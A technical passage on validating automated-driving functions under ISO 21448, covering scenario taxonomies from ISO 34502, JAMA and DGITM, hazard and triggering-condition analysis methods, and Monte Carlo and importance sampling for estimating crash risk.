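The symbol ⊗ means that the behaviour takes place under those conditions. Pairing each of the eight motorway behaviours with each of the 144 combinations of surroundings in the earlier table would give 1,152 families.

In Shinde and colleagues' worked example, a truck on a three-lane motorway must change lanes to avoid an obstacle. It is raining at night, the friction coefficient is 0.6, and another vehicle is cutting into the target lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The truck passes the test if it keeps a minimum time to collision, stays within a limit on sideways acceleration and settles in its new lane within three seconds. Shinde and colleagues leave the first two limits as symbols and raise the minimum time to collision by 20 per cent for rain and darkness, a figure they chose only for illustration. They also describe the whole taxonomy as illustrative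 and incomplete.

Starting from behaviours ties each class to something the function must be able to do, but developers who search recordings for members of a class may miss failures. If the function doesn't detect a car cutting in, it doesn't respond, and a program that labels recordings by the vehicle's response would label the event as lane keeping. The failure would then be missing from the class meant to reveal it. Shinde and colleagues give each behaviour a trigger, such as the detection of an object, and labelling by trigger solves the problem as long as something other than the function itself detects the object.

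### The 24 traffic classes of ISO 34502

For motorways, developers can start from ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (November 2022), which applies to limited-access highways. They must use it together with ISO 21448, and it mainly adds detail to the search for triggering conditions in Clause 7 of that standard. In ISO 34502, a risk factor is a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, and a critical scenario contains at least one risk factor.

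The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, decisions or vehicle control. For example, spray can hide a car, another driver can cut in, and a gust or slippery surface can take the car off its path. JAMA uses the same three groups, and has developers start with a traffic class and add a perception problem to it, so the function has to avoid the car that cuts in even in spray. Three short lists are easier to write than one long one, but tests still have to cover the combinations.

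For vehicle control, JAMA instead sets a worst case. On a motorway, the function must stay in its lane on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, in a bend with a radius of 460 metres and in a crosswind of up to 10 m/s, all at once. These values assume a speed of 100 km/h, at which a flat bend of this radius uses about 57 per cent of the available grip. JAMA accepts up to 75 per cent as controllable, but at 130 km/h the bend would use 96 per cent. Developers in other countries can adopt the category, but they therefore have to work out the values for their own roads and speeds.

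The traffic classes come from a grid. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024) reproduces it, with the classes numbered from 1 to 24. There are three road shapes, which on a motorway are the main carriageway, a merge and an exit. The ego vehicle either keeps its lane or changes lanes, and the other vehicle cuts in, cuts out, accelerates or decelerates. This gives

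```
3 road shapes × 2 own manoeuvres × 4 manoeuvres of the other vehicle = 24
```

The often-quoted figure of 24 is therefore correct, but it depends on how finely the categories divide traffic. Classes 9 to 24 repeat classes 1 to 8 on the two other road shapes, so the grid contains only eight different interactions. Class 1, for example, is the cut-in on the main carriageway. In half of the 24 classes, the ego vehicle changes lanes. The example function never does this, so 12 classes remain.

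Similar grids have different totals. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver2.0*, from December 2021, includes ramps as a fourth road shape and driving in step with the ego vehicle as a fifth manoeuvre. This gives 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations, of which JAMA considered 32 possible in real traffic. The 2026 version adds intersections, turning and oncoming traffic, and has 58 classes: 16 on ordinary stretches of road, 12 at merges, 12 at exits and 18 at intersections. The motorway cut-in is No. 4 in the 2026 version.

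Each class is based on a more detailed analysis of vehicle positions. The 2021 version places other vehicles in eight positions around the ego vehicle and checks, for each position and manoeuvre, whether the other vehicle could get in the ego vehicle's way. JAMA leaves out braking by a car behind the ego vehicle because it cannot do so. A ninth position, ahead of the vehicle in front, is needed for cut-outs, in which the car ahead swerves away and reveals a slower or stationary one. The published grid then merges many of these positions. For instance, it treats cut-ins from the left and right alike, even though a car overtaking on the left is usually faster than the ego vehicle and a car joining from a slip road is often slower.

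JAMA describes its grid as comprehensive for interactions between two vehicles. This is true by construction if every such interaction falls into some cell, but it is less clear that the categories leave no gaps. A pedestrian on the hard shoulder or a load falling from a truck has no obvious place among the 24 classes of ISO 34502, though both happen on motorways. Broader categories make completeness easier to achieve because fewer events fall outside them, but the events within each category then differ more from one another.

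ISO 34502 contains a second method, for situations in which several vehicles matter at once. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies it to a merge with four lanes and five cars, including the ego vehicle. A zone graph divides the road into zones and ignores its exact shape, and a table called a Zwicky box lists which road users may occupy each zone. The situations fall into two equivalence classes, "passable" and "not passable", depending on whether the ego vehicle can merge safely. This is closer to what a tester wants from a class, because its members share an outcome as well as an appearance. But the number of possible occupancies still grows quickly with the number of zones, and six zones that can each be empty or hold a car already allow 2⁶ = 64.

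### Knowledge compared with data

Experts derived the ISO grid by reasoning about roads and vehicles, so it can include situations that nobody has recorded. It covers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves out the weaknesses of a specific system, such as an algorithm that fails to classify an object. Because the grid does not depend on a particular product, a regulator or a rival manufacturer can reuse it. However, the missed detections in spray at night belong to a specific system, so developers will find them only if they also analyse their own function.

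Developers can instead derive classes from records of what has happened. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) describes a project that builds typologies from reports of automated vehicle crashes and California disengagements, which are occasions when the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. The project then measures how often each type of pre-crash scenario occurs and how much harm it does. Developers need these frequencies to estimate risk, and no grid can supply them.

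JAMA objects that a catalogue built from data is only as complete as the data, and that public recordings consist mostly of images and vehicle paths, which seldom show why a sensor failed or a car lost its grip. Both objections are sound, but a grid drawn up by experts can also have gaps.

Crash records are biased because most of them describe human failures. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French government's directorate for transport and infrastructure, notes that people avoid some accidents by interacting with one another, and that these near accidents could become real ones once a machine is driving. For example, a motorway driver may ease off after seeing the car alongside edge towards the line, and no crash report mentions it. Crash data can also be old, or represent some roads better than others. The French crash database VOIESUR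 draws on accidents from 2011, and DGITM considers it representative of motorways but less so of cities, where accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists differ from those on motorways.

In practice, each approach is used to correct the other. JAMA takes the ranges for its logical scenarios from recorded traffic and checks its grid for gaps against German, American and Japanese crash data. This check can prove that a class is missing, but finding no gaps shows only that the grid has classes for the accidents that human drivers have already had.

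To make this check routine, DGITM draws scenarios from four sources (the system's design, accidents, risk analysis and test driving) and tries to describe each one with the features already in the catalogue. If a scenario can't be described this way, the catalogue is missing either a value or a whole feature. The developers add it and recombine the features and their values, which also produces scenarios that nobody has observed.

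Two entries from a later French list show how this would work for the cut-in. The first is a cut-in "with a very high-speed differential". The illustrative ranges used earlier stop at a difference of −30 km/h, so they exclude a truck that pulls out at 80 km/h in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h. The developers would have to extend the range. The second is a cut-in across several lanes by a driver trying to reach an exit. No parameter in the example records how many lanes the car crosses, so the developers would have to add a new feature. The catalogue would then also contain cut-ins across several lanes in fog and at night.

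### The French lists of functional scenarios

Those entries come from a seminar that DGITM held in September 2024 with other authorities and technical organisations. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) presents the results in seven families:

- manoeuvres that driving examiners commonly assess
- situations that are frequent in crash data
- conflicts at intersections
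- encounters with vulnerable road users elsewhere
- secondary accidents, in which a response to one road user endangers another
- situations that call for caution although no collision is imminent
- courtesy, such as letting a car merge into a traffic jam

The families overlap, and some scenarios appear more than once. DGITM accepts this because it intends the lists as a check for overlooked scenarios, and duplicates do no harm in such a check. If developers have not considered a listed scenario that can occur in the function's ODD, an assessor has reason to suspect that they have overlooked others. Handling every listed scenario does not prove that a function is safe, and the manufacturer remains responsible for finding scenarios that are not on the lists.

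The number of combinations in an earlier DGITM catalogue, reprinted with the lists, shows why the participants worked with short verbal descriptions. For driving along a lane with no hazard, the catalogue combines seven road layouts, four kinds of roadside, two surfaces, straight or curved road, flat or sloping road, a neighbouring vehicle or none, and good or poor visibility, which gives 896 combinations. Meeting oncoming traffic adds another 512.

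For collisions between two vehicles, DGITM also recommends combining the vehicles' manoeuvres first and adding the surroundings afterwards, because a cut-in is much the same event on many roads. It recommends starting with the scene when the right response is caution. A bus at a stop or a row of parked cars is a reason to slow down before any pedestrian has appeared, so a catalogue that begins with the actions of other road users would miss such situations.

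The French and Japanese approaches differ on what JAMA calls pre-critical conditions, such as driving behind a truck whose load looks ready to fall. JAMA excludes them, arguing that nobody can yet tell whether a collision will follow and that manufacturers should compete on how well their systems anticipate danger. In its 2021 version, JAMA adds that a car that brakes at every potential risk would create new ones. Excluding these conditions makes the tests uniform and their results clear, but a function could then pass every test in the grid by reacting well at the last moment, without ever driving in a way that avoids such moments.

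### City streets

Scenario classes are harder to choose for city driving because more road users have to be considered. On the motorway, one other vehicle with nine possible manoeuvres gave 144 × 9 = 1,296 classes. With three other road users, each with nine options, the same table would have 144 × 9³ = 104,976 classes. Many would be harmless or impossible, but someone would have to identify them.

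Most catalogues avoid this growth by concentrating on pairs of road users. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* notes that the scenarios in the European Union's regulation on automated driving mainly involve the ego vehicle and one other road user. It proposes adding vehicles that hide someone from view or block the intended manoeuvre. In a city, this third party often creates the danger, as when a parked van conceals a cyclist approaching a junction. JAMA breaks such events into sequences, such as the car ahead braking, the ego vehicle swerving, and another vehicle moving into the space the ego vehicle was heading for. That works when each event causes the next, but it works poorly for a busy crossing where several people act at once and each watches the others.

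Sources differ in how finely they divide scenarios with pedestrians. In the taxonomy by Shinde and colleagues, a single behaviour covers crosswalks and all vulnerable road users. JAMA has eight classes for pedestrians, based on two kinds of place (at an intersection or away from one), two manoeuvres by the ego vehicle in each, and whether the pedestrian is already in the vehicle's path or enters it. JAMA keeps the number low because finer divisions would make completeness harder to demonstrate. The French seminar listed about forty scenarios with vulnerable road users just for places away from intersections, including a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back, and a child who runs after a ball from behind parked cars. A function might handle most people who step into the road and still fail with the one who turns back, so a good result for JAMA's broad class is weak evidence about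 that case.

Traffic rules add another feature that motorways largely lack. DGITM arranged the European scenarios in a table of 60 rows, distinguishing intersections with no signals, with priority signs, with traffic lights and with a police officer directing traffic. Sixteen rows cover going straight on. Right turns and left turns have only one row each, which doesn't specify the type of control or the other road users, although a left turn across oncoming traffic is among the harder things a driver does. The level of detail in such a table can depend more on which combinations were easy to write down than on which are dangerous.

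Some traffic rules are unwritten. Drivers at a crowded junction settle who goes first by creeping forward, waiting or waving, and what happens depends on how each interprets the other's actions. DGITM suggests deriving scenarios from the most general duties in the highway code, such as neither surprising others nor being surprised by them. Such a duty applies even to situations that no list contains, but it does not define the boundaries between scenario classes.

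## How are hazards and triggering conditions tied to scenario classes?

A catalogue of scenario classes describes what the ego vehicle may meet on the road, but not what the driving function may do wrong there. Developers therefore identify which vehicle behaviours could injure someone and search for the conditions that would trigger them. They then assign each condition to the classes in which it can occur, which often changes the boundaries of a class.

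### From ice on a truck to an injury

Ice on a truck's roof can break off in plates and hit the vehicle behind. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Lina Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use this example to trace every link from a functional insufficiency to an injury.

Suppose an automated car follows a truck carrying ice on its roof and cannot perceive this load well. The ice is the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to drop back. The resulting short distance is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, but it hurts nobody as long as the ice stays on the roof. When plates of ice begin to fall, the hazard coincides with conditions in which it can cause harm, and this combination is a hazardous event. Harm follows if the plates hit the car and injure someone inside.

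Falling ice can also expose a different weakness, a badly specified evasive manoeuvre. The table compares the two chains.

| Link | Ice lying on the roof | Ice falling off |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Limited perception of the load ahead | Badly specified evasive manoeuvre |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its distance unchanged | The car swerves |
| Hazard | Too short a distance | An unsafe path, or a skidding car |
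| What the scenario adds | The ice falls | A vehicle in the next lane, or an icy road with no barrier between directions |
| Harm | Injuries from the ice | Injuries from a side collision, a rollover or oncoming traffic |

In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) places each component of risk in the chain from triggering condition to harm. Occurrence is the probability of meeting the triggering condition. Exposure concerns the scenario in which the hazard can cause harm, controllability is the chance of still preventing that harm, and severity concerns the harm itself.

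Falling ice triggers the swerve in one chain, but in the other it only turns an existing hazard into a hazardous event. A catalogue that lists "falling ice" as a triggering condition is therefore incomplete unless it also names the insufficiency. The two chains can also end in the same harm. If a collision-avoidance system cuts the swerve short, the ice may still hit the car, so an estimate of that risk has to include both chains.

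In some of ISO's examples, the collision itself is the hazard. Putze and colleagues instead treat the short distance that precedes the collision as the hazard, because emergency braking can then count as controlling the hazard until impact.

### Circular and missing definitions

ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, but neither it nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The diagrams in ISO 21448 imply that hazardous behaviour results from an activated functional insufficiency and may lead to a hazard. This explanation is circular because the definitions of functional insufficiency, triggering condition and hazard all rely on hazardous behaviour. The definition of SOTIF depends on the same terms, and Putze and colleagues conclude that even the standard's central aim is ill-defined.

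They break the circle by starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines independently as injury or damage to people's health. A hazard becomes simply a potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards. Hazardous behaviour becomes behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, and the other definitions can then build on it. Putze and colleagues also propose repairs for five further terms:

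| Term | Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Appears in a risk diagram without a definition | The probability of encountering a triggering condition in operation |
| Scenario | Depends on the undefined word "situation" | The original research definition, which does not need that word |
| Hazardous event | May or may not be a single point in time | A point in time at which a hazard meets a scenario where it can cause harm |
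| Exposure | Refers to failures, as in ISO 26262 | Being in a scenario where the hazard can cause harm if the hazardous behaviour coincides with it |
| Controllability | Counts only people's reactions | Counts the automated system's reactions too |

Counting the system's own reactions matters for a Level 3 function, because a driver who is reading cannot brake in the first second of a cut-in. But this is safe only if those reactions do not share the weakness under study. If that weakness is a blinded camera, for example, an emergency brake that relies on the same camera adds little control.

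Loose definitions cause trouble when a company wants to limit how often hazardous behaviour may occur, because two teams could count different events. They matter little when engineers are discussing one case, since most would agree that braking too late is hazardous. Putze and colleagues also acknowledge that consistent terms are not necessarily useful. ISO 21448 equates the intended functionality with the specified functionality, although what society expects, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ.

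### Screening hazards under Clause 6

Clause 6 requires developers to identify hazardous events and decide which of them need an acceptance criterion. The standard uses two scales from ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it).

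ISO 21448 uses the severity and controllability ratings only to check whether either is zero. If one is, developers document the evidence for that rating. Otherwise, they must set an acceptance criterion. For example, if the ego vehicle brakes too late after a cut-in at 120 km/h, the crash could kill someone and a distracted driver may not prevent it, so developers must set a criterion for this event.

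This screening does not consider exposure, which ISO 26262 does. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) show how this can matter, using a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software misclassifies a road as suitable, the function may switch on and the driver may let go while the car still needs steering.

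Abbaspour and colleagues rated this hazard S2 and C2. Their ISO 26262 analysis classified it as QM (quality management), which carries no Automotive Safety Integrity Level, but the SOTIF screening retained it because both values were above zero. Under ISO 26262, a hazard rated S2 and C2 is QM only when exposure is low or very low. Medium exposure gives level A, and high exposure gives level B. A screening that ignores exposure therefore keeps rare events that ISO 26262 would classify as QM. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that developers often wrongly assume that QM components cannot cause SOTIF hazards, which is especially risky for components that use machine learning.

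Putze and colleagues see the simpler screening as a step backwards from ISO 26262 and object that ISO 21448 gives no general reason for it. They also find the C0 and S0 ratings inconsistent. C0 means controllable "in general", which still allows a small chance of harm, whereas S0 means no harm at all. Strictly speaking, no hazard can be rated S0, since a hazard is by definition a potential source of harm. They suggest defining S0 as "no harm in general".

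Leaving exposure out of a first filter is defensible, since it prevents anyone from dismissing a cut-in in spray because it is rare. Reducing severity to yes or no is harder to justify, because hazards that could cause a bruise and hazards that could cause a death both pass the screening, and developers can't tell from the result which to work on first.

### Searching for triggering conditions under Clause 7

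Clause 7 calls for a systematic analysis of potential functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, based on expert knowledge. The analysis may be qualitative or quantitative. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it ends with a decision on whether the function can be safe enough without further changes. The residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may expose particular road users to unreasonable risk. The second condition covers cases where the average risk is low but the risk to one group, such as motorcyclists, is too high.

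One way to search for hazards is to apply guide words such as "too late", "too little" or "too long" to each intended action and ask what would follow. The technique comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which many industries use. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, adapted it to driving scenarios in work at Volkswagen. Experts divide a scenario into the manoeuvres the car should perform and use a look-up table to turn each into possible wrong manoeuvres. For each hazardous manoeuvre, they fill in a grid of scene elements against the stages of the driving system, from sensing to action.

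In Zhu's worked example, the car should pass a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, but stops instead. The grid led to several possible causes. Radar reflections from a steep slope could create a phantom object, software could misjudge a cyclist who is touching a bicycle rack, and the planner could misread a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist is about to pull out.

Sixteen experts tried the method in four workshops on ten scenarios, which Zhu had taken from 192 minutes of video recorded in Hamburg. They identified 122 conditions, most of which affect sensing. Only 15 appeared in more than one scenario, but all 122 fitted into eight clusters. The largest were features of objects (29), the behaviour of road users (25), ambiguous traffic guidance (19) and occlusion (18). The ten scenarios were therefore far from covering all the individual conditions. One expert found it hard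 to tell when a scenario was "done".

The last workshop raises doubts about the method's efficiency. Six experts found 20 triggering conditions by applying every step to one scenario, then 43 by using the grid alone, without any scenario, in a session planned for 20 minutes. However, the longer procedure links each condition to a manoeuvre and a scenario, which developers need when they assign the condition to a class.

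Tree methods work backwards from a hazard. Zhu describes an example from ISO 21448 in which the hazard is sudden deceleration, the insufficiency is software that mistakes an object for an obstacle, and the triggering condition is a large branch hanging over the road. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the hazard. For late braking in the cut-in, the blinded camera and the software that rejects radar-only objects form one such set, so removing either cause stops this set from causing late braking.

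Zhu notes that a fault tree shows how known conditions combine but gives little help in finding new ones. The same applies to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work forwards from a list of components and their possible failures. Adee, in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, adds that FMEA covers single failures, while fault tree analysis treats basic events as independent. Neither assumption suits a cut-in in which the other car also causes the spray. Trees are more useful for record-keeping. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend assigning every cause at the end of a branch to a scenario class, so that each class can have its own validation targets.

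System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats driving as a control loop. Analysts draw the controllers and the feedback between them, then ask when a command would be unsafe. A braking command, for example, can be missing, unnecessary, late, too weak or too short. STPA suits SOTIF well because it can identify hazards that arise without any component failing.

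In *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined STPA with guide words for an automated shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo. They found 35 malfunctions in five modules and traced them to five main hazardous conditions of the vehicle. They then turned the results into test parameters. For example, the guide word "less than intended", applied to perception, became a larger error in an object's measured position, which a simulation can vary continuously. A single parameter can therefore represent rain, fog or a weak algorithm, but someone must still find out how large an error a given condition, such as spray, causes.

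According to Zhu, STPA gives too little guidance on how to find the scenarios that might cause an unsafe command, so experts have to brainstorm, and their ideas may be similar.

The remaining methods start from recorded drives. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their influences, with a probability for each combination. Adee, at the supplier Bosch, used one to link occlusion, reflections, cut-off objects and weather to vehicles that a lidar system had failed to detect. Adee then used statistical tests to look for scenes with missed detections that these factors did not explain well. The results suggested that traffic density also mattered, so Adee added it to the network as a new triggering condition. The experts had not listed this condition, but its association with missed detections does not prove that it causes them. Dense traffic also hides more cars behind others, so the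 effects of density and occlusion are hard to separate.

Safety-driver takeovers during test drives can also show directly where a function struggles. Zhu collected 146 of these disengagements from Volkswagen's automated test cars in Hamburg, each with five seconds of data before and after the takeover. A program corrected the recorded objects, removed irrelevant and phantom ones, and wrote each scene as an OpenSCENARIO file. In ten validation scenes, it reduced 1,154 objects to 71 and kept all 50 that people had marked as relevant.

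However, the program can only reconstruct what the car's sensors and software detected. If spray hid the other car throughout a cut-in, the other car would be missing from the reconstruction and the simulated drive would look harmless. Zhu therefore suggests that engineers examine the planning software first if the dangerous behaviour recurs in simulation, and perception if it does not. Zhu could not test this idea because the original driving software was no longer available. Some takeovers also result from faults or overcautious safety drivers, so someone has to sort the recordings beforehand.

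### Two hazards in the cut-in

For the motorway function, the search might produce these two entries for the cut-in:

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Hazardous event | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray at night hides the car that cuts in | The camera loses the car, and the software rejects objects that only the radar reports | The ego vehicle brakes late | The distance is too short and the car ahead is slower | Injuries when the ego vehicle hits the car ahead |
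| Spray remains in the air after a cut-in with a generous gap | The lidar software reports an object that does not exist | The ego vehicle brakes hard without cause | The ego vehicle slows suddenly with another vehicle close behind | Injuries when the vehicle behind hits the ego vehicle |

The spray tests by Walz and colleagues give some support for both insufficiencies. A car can also brake without cause when there is no spray. In an example from Zhu, a car mistakes a gantry over the road for a wall and brakes, and the vehicle behind runs into it.

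The two entries have opposite pass criteria, since the function must brake in one case and must not brake hard in the other. A change that helps with one may make the other worse. If the developers let a single sensor trigger braking, the radar can compensate for the blinded camera, but phantom objects from the lidar can also stop the car. The developers therefore need to repeat both sets of tests after changing either threshold.

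The late-braking entry gives developers a reason to split the class, because a test on a dry road provides little evidence about the same cut-in in spray. They can test wet nights separately from the rest of the class.

It also narrows the ranges within the new class. The software in the spray tests often missed the car at 8 to 16 metres at night. If those distances also applied at motorway speed, the search could concentrate on gaps of 10 to 16 metres, out of the original 10 to 60, and on negative speed differences, because the gap closes only if the other car is slower. These are 9 per cent of the original combinations of gap and speed difference. The developers cannot discard the rest, because the function may fail there for other reasons.

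The entry for braking without cause extends the class instead, because its hazardous event requires a vehicle close behind and none of the cut-in's four parameters describes one. Without that vehicle, a simulation would show the unnecessary braking but never a collision. For the same reason, Zhu's reconstruction program always retains the vehicle directly behind the test car, even though German traffic rules do not oblige a driver to pay it special attention.

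### Adding a condition to a scenario the function has passed

If a function fails in a new scenario with rain, a cyclist and a narrow road, the result does not show which condition caused it to fail. Zhu therefore starts with a reference scenario that the function has already passed and adds a single condition. If the function then fails, the added condition is the likely cause.

Adding a triggering condition must not turn the scenario into a different one. The scenario must already contain the road layout and traffic signs that the condition needs, and the other road users must be able to continue as before. For example, roadworks in the middle of the lane do not fit a scenario in which the ego vehicle follows another car, because they would also block that car. Zhu compared 12 conditions with 16 reference scenarios and found 94 of the 192 pairs compatible.

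The same rules restrict the parameter ranges, as a simulated example shows. The ego vehicle follows a car on a two-way road 308 metres long. The added condition is an oncoming vehicle that moves into the ego lane to overtake a stationary one. It must start this manoeuvre at the 150-metre mark, after the car ahead of the ego vehicle has passed that point. The car ahead starts at 120 metres and drives at 8.33 m/s, so it needs 3.6 seconds to get there. If the oncoming vehicle starts at position *s* with speed *v*, it must take longer than that:

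```
(s − 150) / v > 3.6
```

With speeds up to 50 km/h and starting points anywhere on the road, this leaves about 43 per cent of the original combinations. Zhu chose three of them and ran them with the open-source driving software Apollo, which received perfect information about its surroundings:

| Start of the oncoming vehicle | Its speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 190 m | 9 m/s | Passed, with 16.3 m to spare |
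| 190 m | 11.11 m/s | Near miss, with 5.6 m to spare |
| 210 m | 11.11 m/s | Collision |

Since perception was perfect, the failure came from planning. Apollo reacted only when the predicted path of the oncoming vehicle crossed its own, although a stationary vehicle in the other lane was an early sign that someone might pull out. The results also show that a label such as "oncoming vehicle overtakes" does not fully define a triggering condition, because the same manoeuvre was harmless at one speed and starting point and caused a crash at another.

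The rule that other road users continue as before can be unrealistic when a test changes the weather. Drivers may slow down or leave larger gaps in heavy rain, so adding spray to a cut-in recorded on a dry road could produce a combination that rarely occurs. Such a test can still reveal a weakness, but it does not show how often drivers will encounter it.

### When one learned network does the driving

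Most of these methods assume that a driving system senses, then plans, then acts. Zhu's grid has columns for these stages, and analysts building a fault tree need to distinguish a missed detection from a bad decision. An end-to-end system uses a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs for such systems. A modular network has separate parts for perception and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but the parts are trained together. A monolithic network converts sensor data directly into commands.

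A monolithic network may have no output that shows whether it detected the other car. Engineers can still see that the ego vehicle braked late in spray, but not whether the network missed the car or detected it and misjudged the danger. The vehicle-level analysis still applies, including the guide words, the hazards and the screening under Clause 6. But engineers can no longer link a triggering condition to a particular insufficiency, so they lose much of their guidance on what to repair.

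Learned networks are also prone to the abrupt changes between similar scenarios described earlier, which Patel and colleagues call a lack of robustness. They name a second weakness, a lack of generalisation, which means that the system reacts unpredictably to new events, including those that fit no class in the catalogue.

Kou and colleagues extend STPA to the development of the network, from scene selection and data preparation to training, verification and use on the road. They apply it to a Level 3 motorway function with a modular network. One weakness they identify is an incomplete choice of scenes, which biases the training data. For the cut-in, addressing this weakness would mean checking how many examples of spray at night the training set contains. Scenario classes would then help organise the training data as well as the tests.

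This extension is sensible because a gap in the data may be a learned network's closest equivalent to a specification error. However, there is little evidence that it works better. Kou and colleagues rate their method above fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and ordinary STPA for learned systems, but the ratings are their own judgements and they present only selected results. They also analyse the network's internal parts, which a monolithic design does not have in the same form. Sun and colleagues' approach has a similar limit because it adds errors to the output of a perception module and therefore needs one.

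According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the supplement for AI components, recommends following its guidance whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the risk can be traced to that model's behaviour. In their hands-off example, a cause tree leads from the wrong activation to a hidden learning problem. They therefore require diverse sensing methods to confirm that the car is within its ODD, which protects the driver even if nobody can explain the network's mistake.

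Tests from the outside do not need a view of the internal stages. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) treats a scenario as a triggering condition if the system breaks a safety constraint at any time during a simulation of length *T*:

```
g(AS(t)) < 0   for some t from 0 to T
```

Here AS is the autonomous system, and *g* becomes negative when, for example, the system comes closer to an obstacle than permitted. The framework stores each scenario with its measurements and links them to claims in a safety case based on ISO/PAS 8800.

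The test works for any driving software, but it treats the whole scenario as the triggering condition, whereas ISO 21448 uses the term for a specific condition within the scenario. For a cut-in on a wet night, a negative value of *g* does not show whether the spray, the darkness or the short gap was responsible. Developers can narrow down the cause by taking a cut-in that the network has passed and adding the spray alone, then the darkness alone, then both.

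## How are the tests within a class selected and judged?

Testers have to choose which concrete scenarios in a class to run and decide what counts as a pass. How they should choose depends on what they want to learn. Testers looking for faults can go straight to the most dangerous cut-ins, but those estimating risk also have to account for how rarely such cut-ins occur.

### Grids and random draws

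The simplest choice is a grid, such as the 720 combinations of speeds, gaps and lateral speeds described earlier. A grid shows roughly where in the class the function fails, but the share of failed points is not a probability of failure, because the grid gives a 10-metre gap the same weight as a 60-metre one, although drivers leave these gaps with very different frequency. A grid also misses failures between its points. A Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly without lining them up in rows, reduces this problem because each new point tries a new value of every parameter. In a case study, *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) found such sampling useful for spotting patterns and choosing regions to explore further.

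*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the share of the scenario space in which a safety value falls below a threshold, with all parts of the space weighted equally. This avoids collecting large amounts of traffic data, and the paper argues that it gives about the same comparisons between highly automated vehicles as crash rates do. That cannot hold in general, because two functions that each fail in 1 per cent of the space carry very different risks if one fails at gaps that drivers often leave and the other at gaps that hardly any driver leaves.

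To estimate risk, testers can draw parameter values at random from distributions measured in traffic, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, started from 2,916 recorded cut-ins, which they described by almost the same four parameters as the example here. They fitted a probability density *p* to the recordings, and the crash probability then follows from *N* simulated draws:

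```
P(crash) ≈ (1/N) × Σ R(x_k),   with each x_k drawn from p
```

R is 1 if the simulated cut-in ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

The difficulty is the number of runs. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive how many a tester needs for a crash probability γ and a permitted relative error β:

```
N ≥ (z² / β²) × (1 − γ) / γ
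```

At 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. If one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash and the estimate may be off by up to 20 per cent, the formula gives about 9.6 million simulated cut-ins. The three vehicle models in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) crashed far more often, in 0.07 to 0.3 per cent of cut-ins, but would still need between 32,000 and 145,000 runs each.

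### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because testers draw dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur and then correct for doing so. They draw from a new density *p\** and multiply each result by the ratio of the two densities:

```
P(crash) ≈ (1/N) × Σ R(x_k) × p(x_k) / p*(x_k),   with each x_k drawn from p*
```

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight. In 10,000 ordinary draws, about ten would be tight. A tester instead makes half of the draws tight, and 50 of those 5,000 end in a crash. Each tight cut-in has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one crash in 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 draws, on average, to produce one crash.

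The correction works only if the new density can produce every kind of cut-in that leads to a crash. If the function also crashes at wide gaps when spray blinds its camera, and the tester draws only narrow gaps, the estimate leaves out those crashes and the tester cannot tell from the result.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 403,581 lane changes recorded by cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing, fitted distributions to them, and searched for the distortion of these distributions that estimated crashes most efficiently. In 1,000 simulated miles, their model of an automated vehicle then faced challenges that would take 2 to 20 million miles to encounter on the road.

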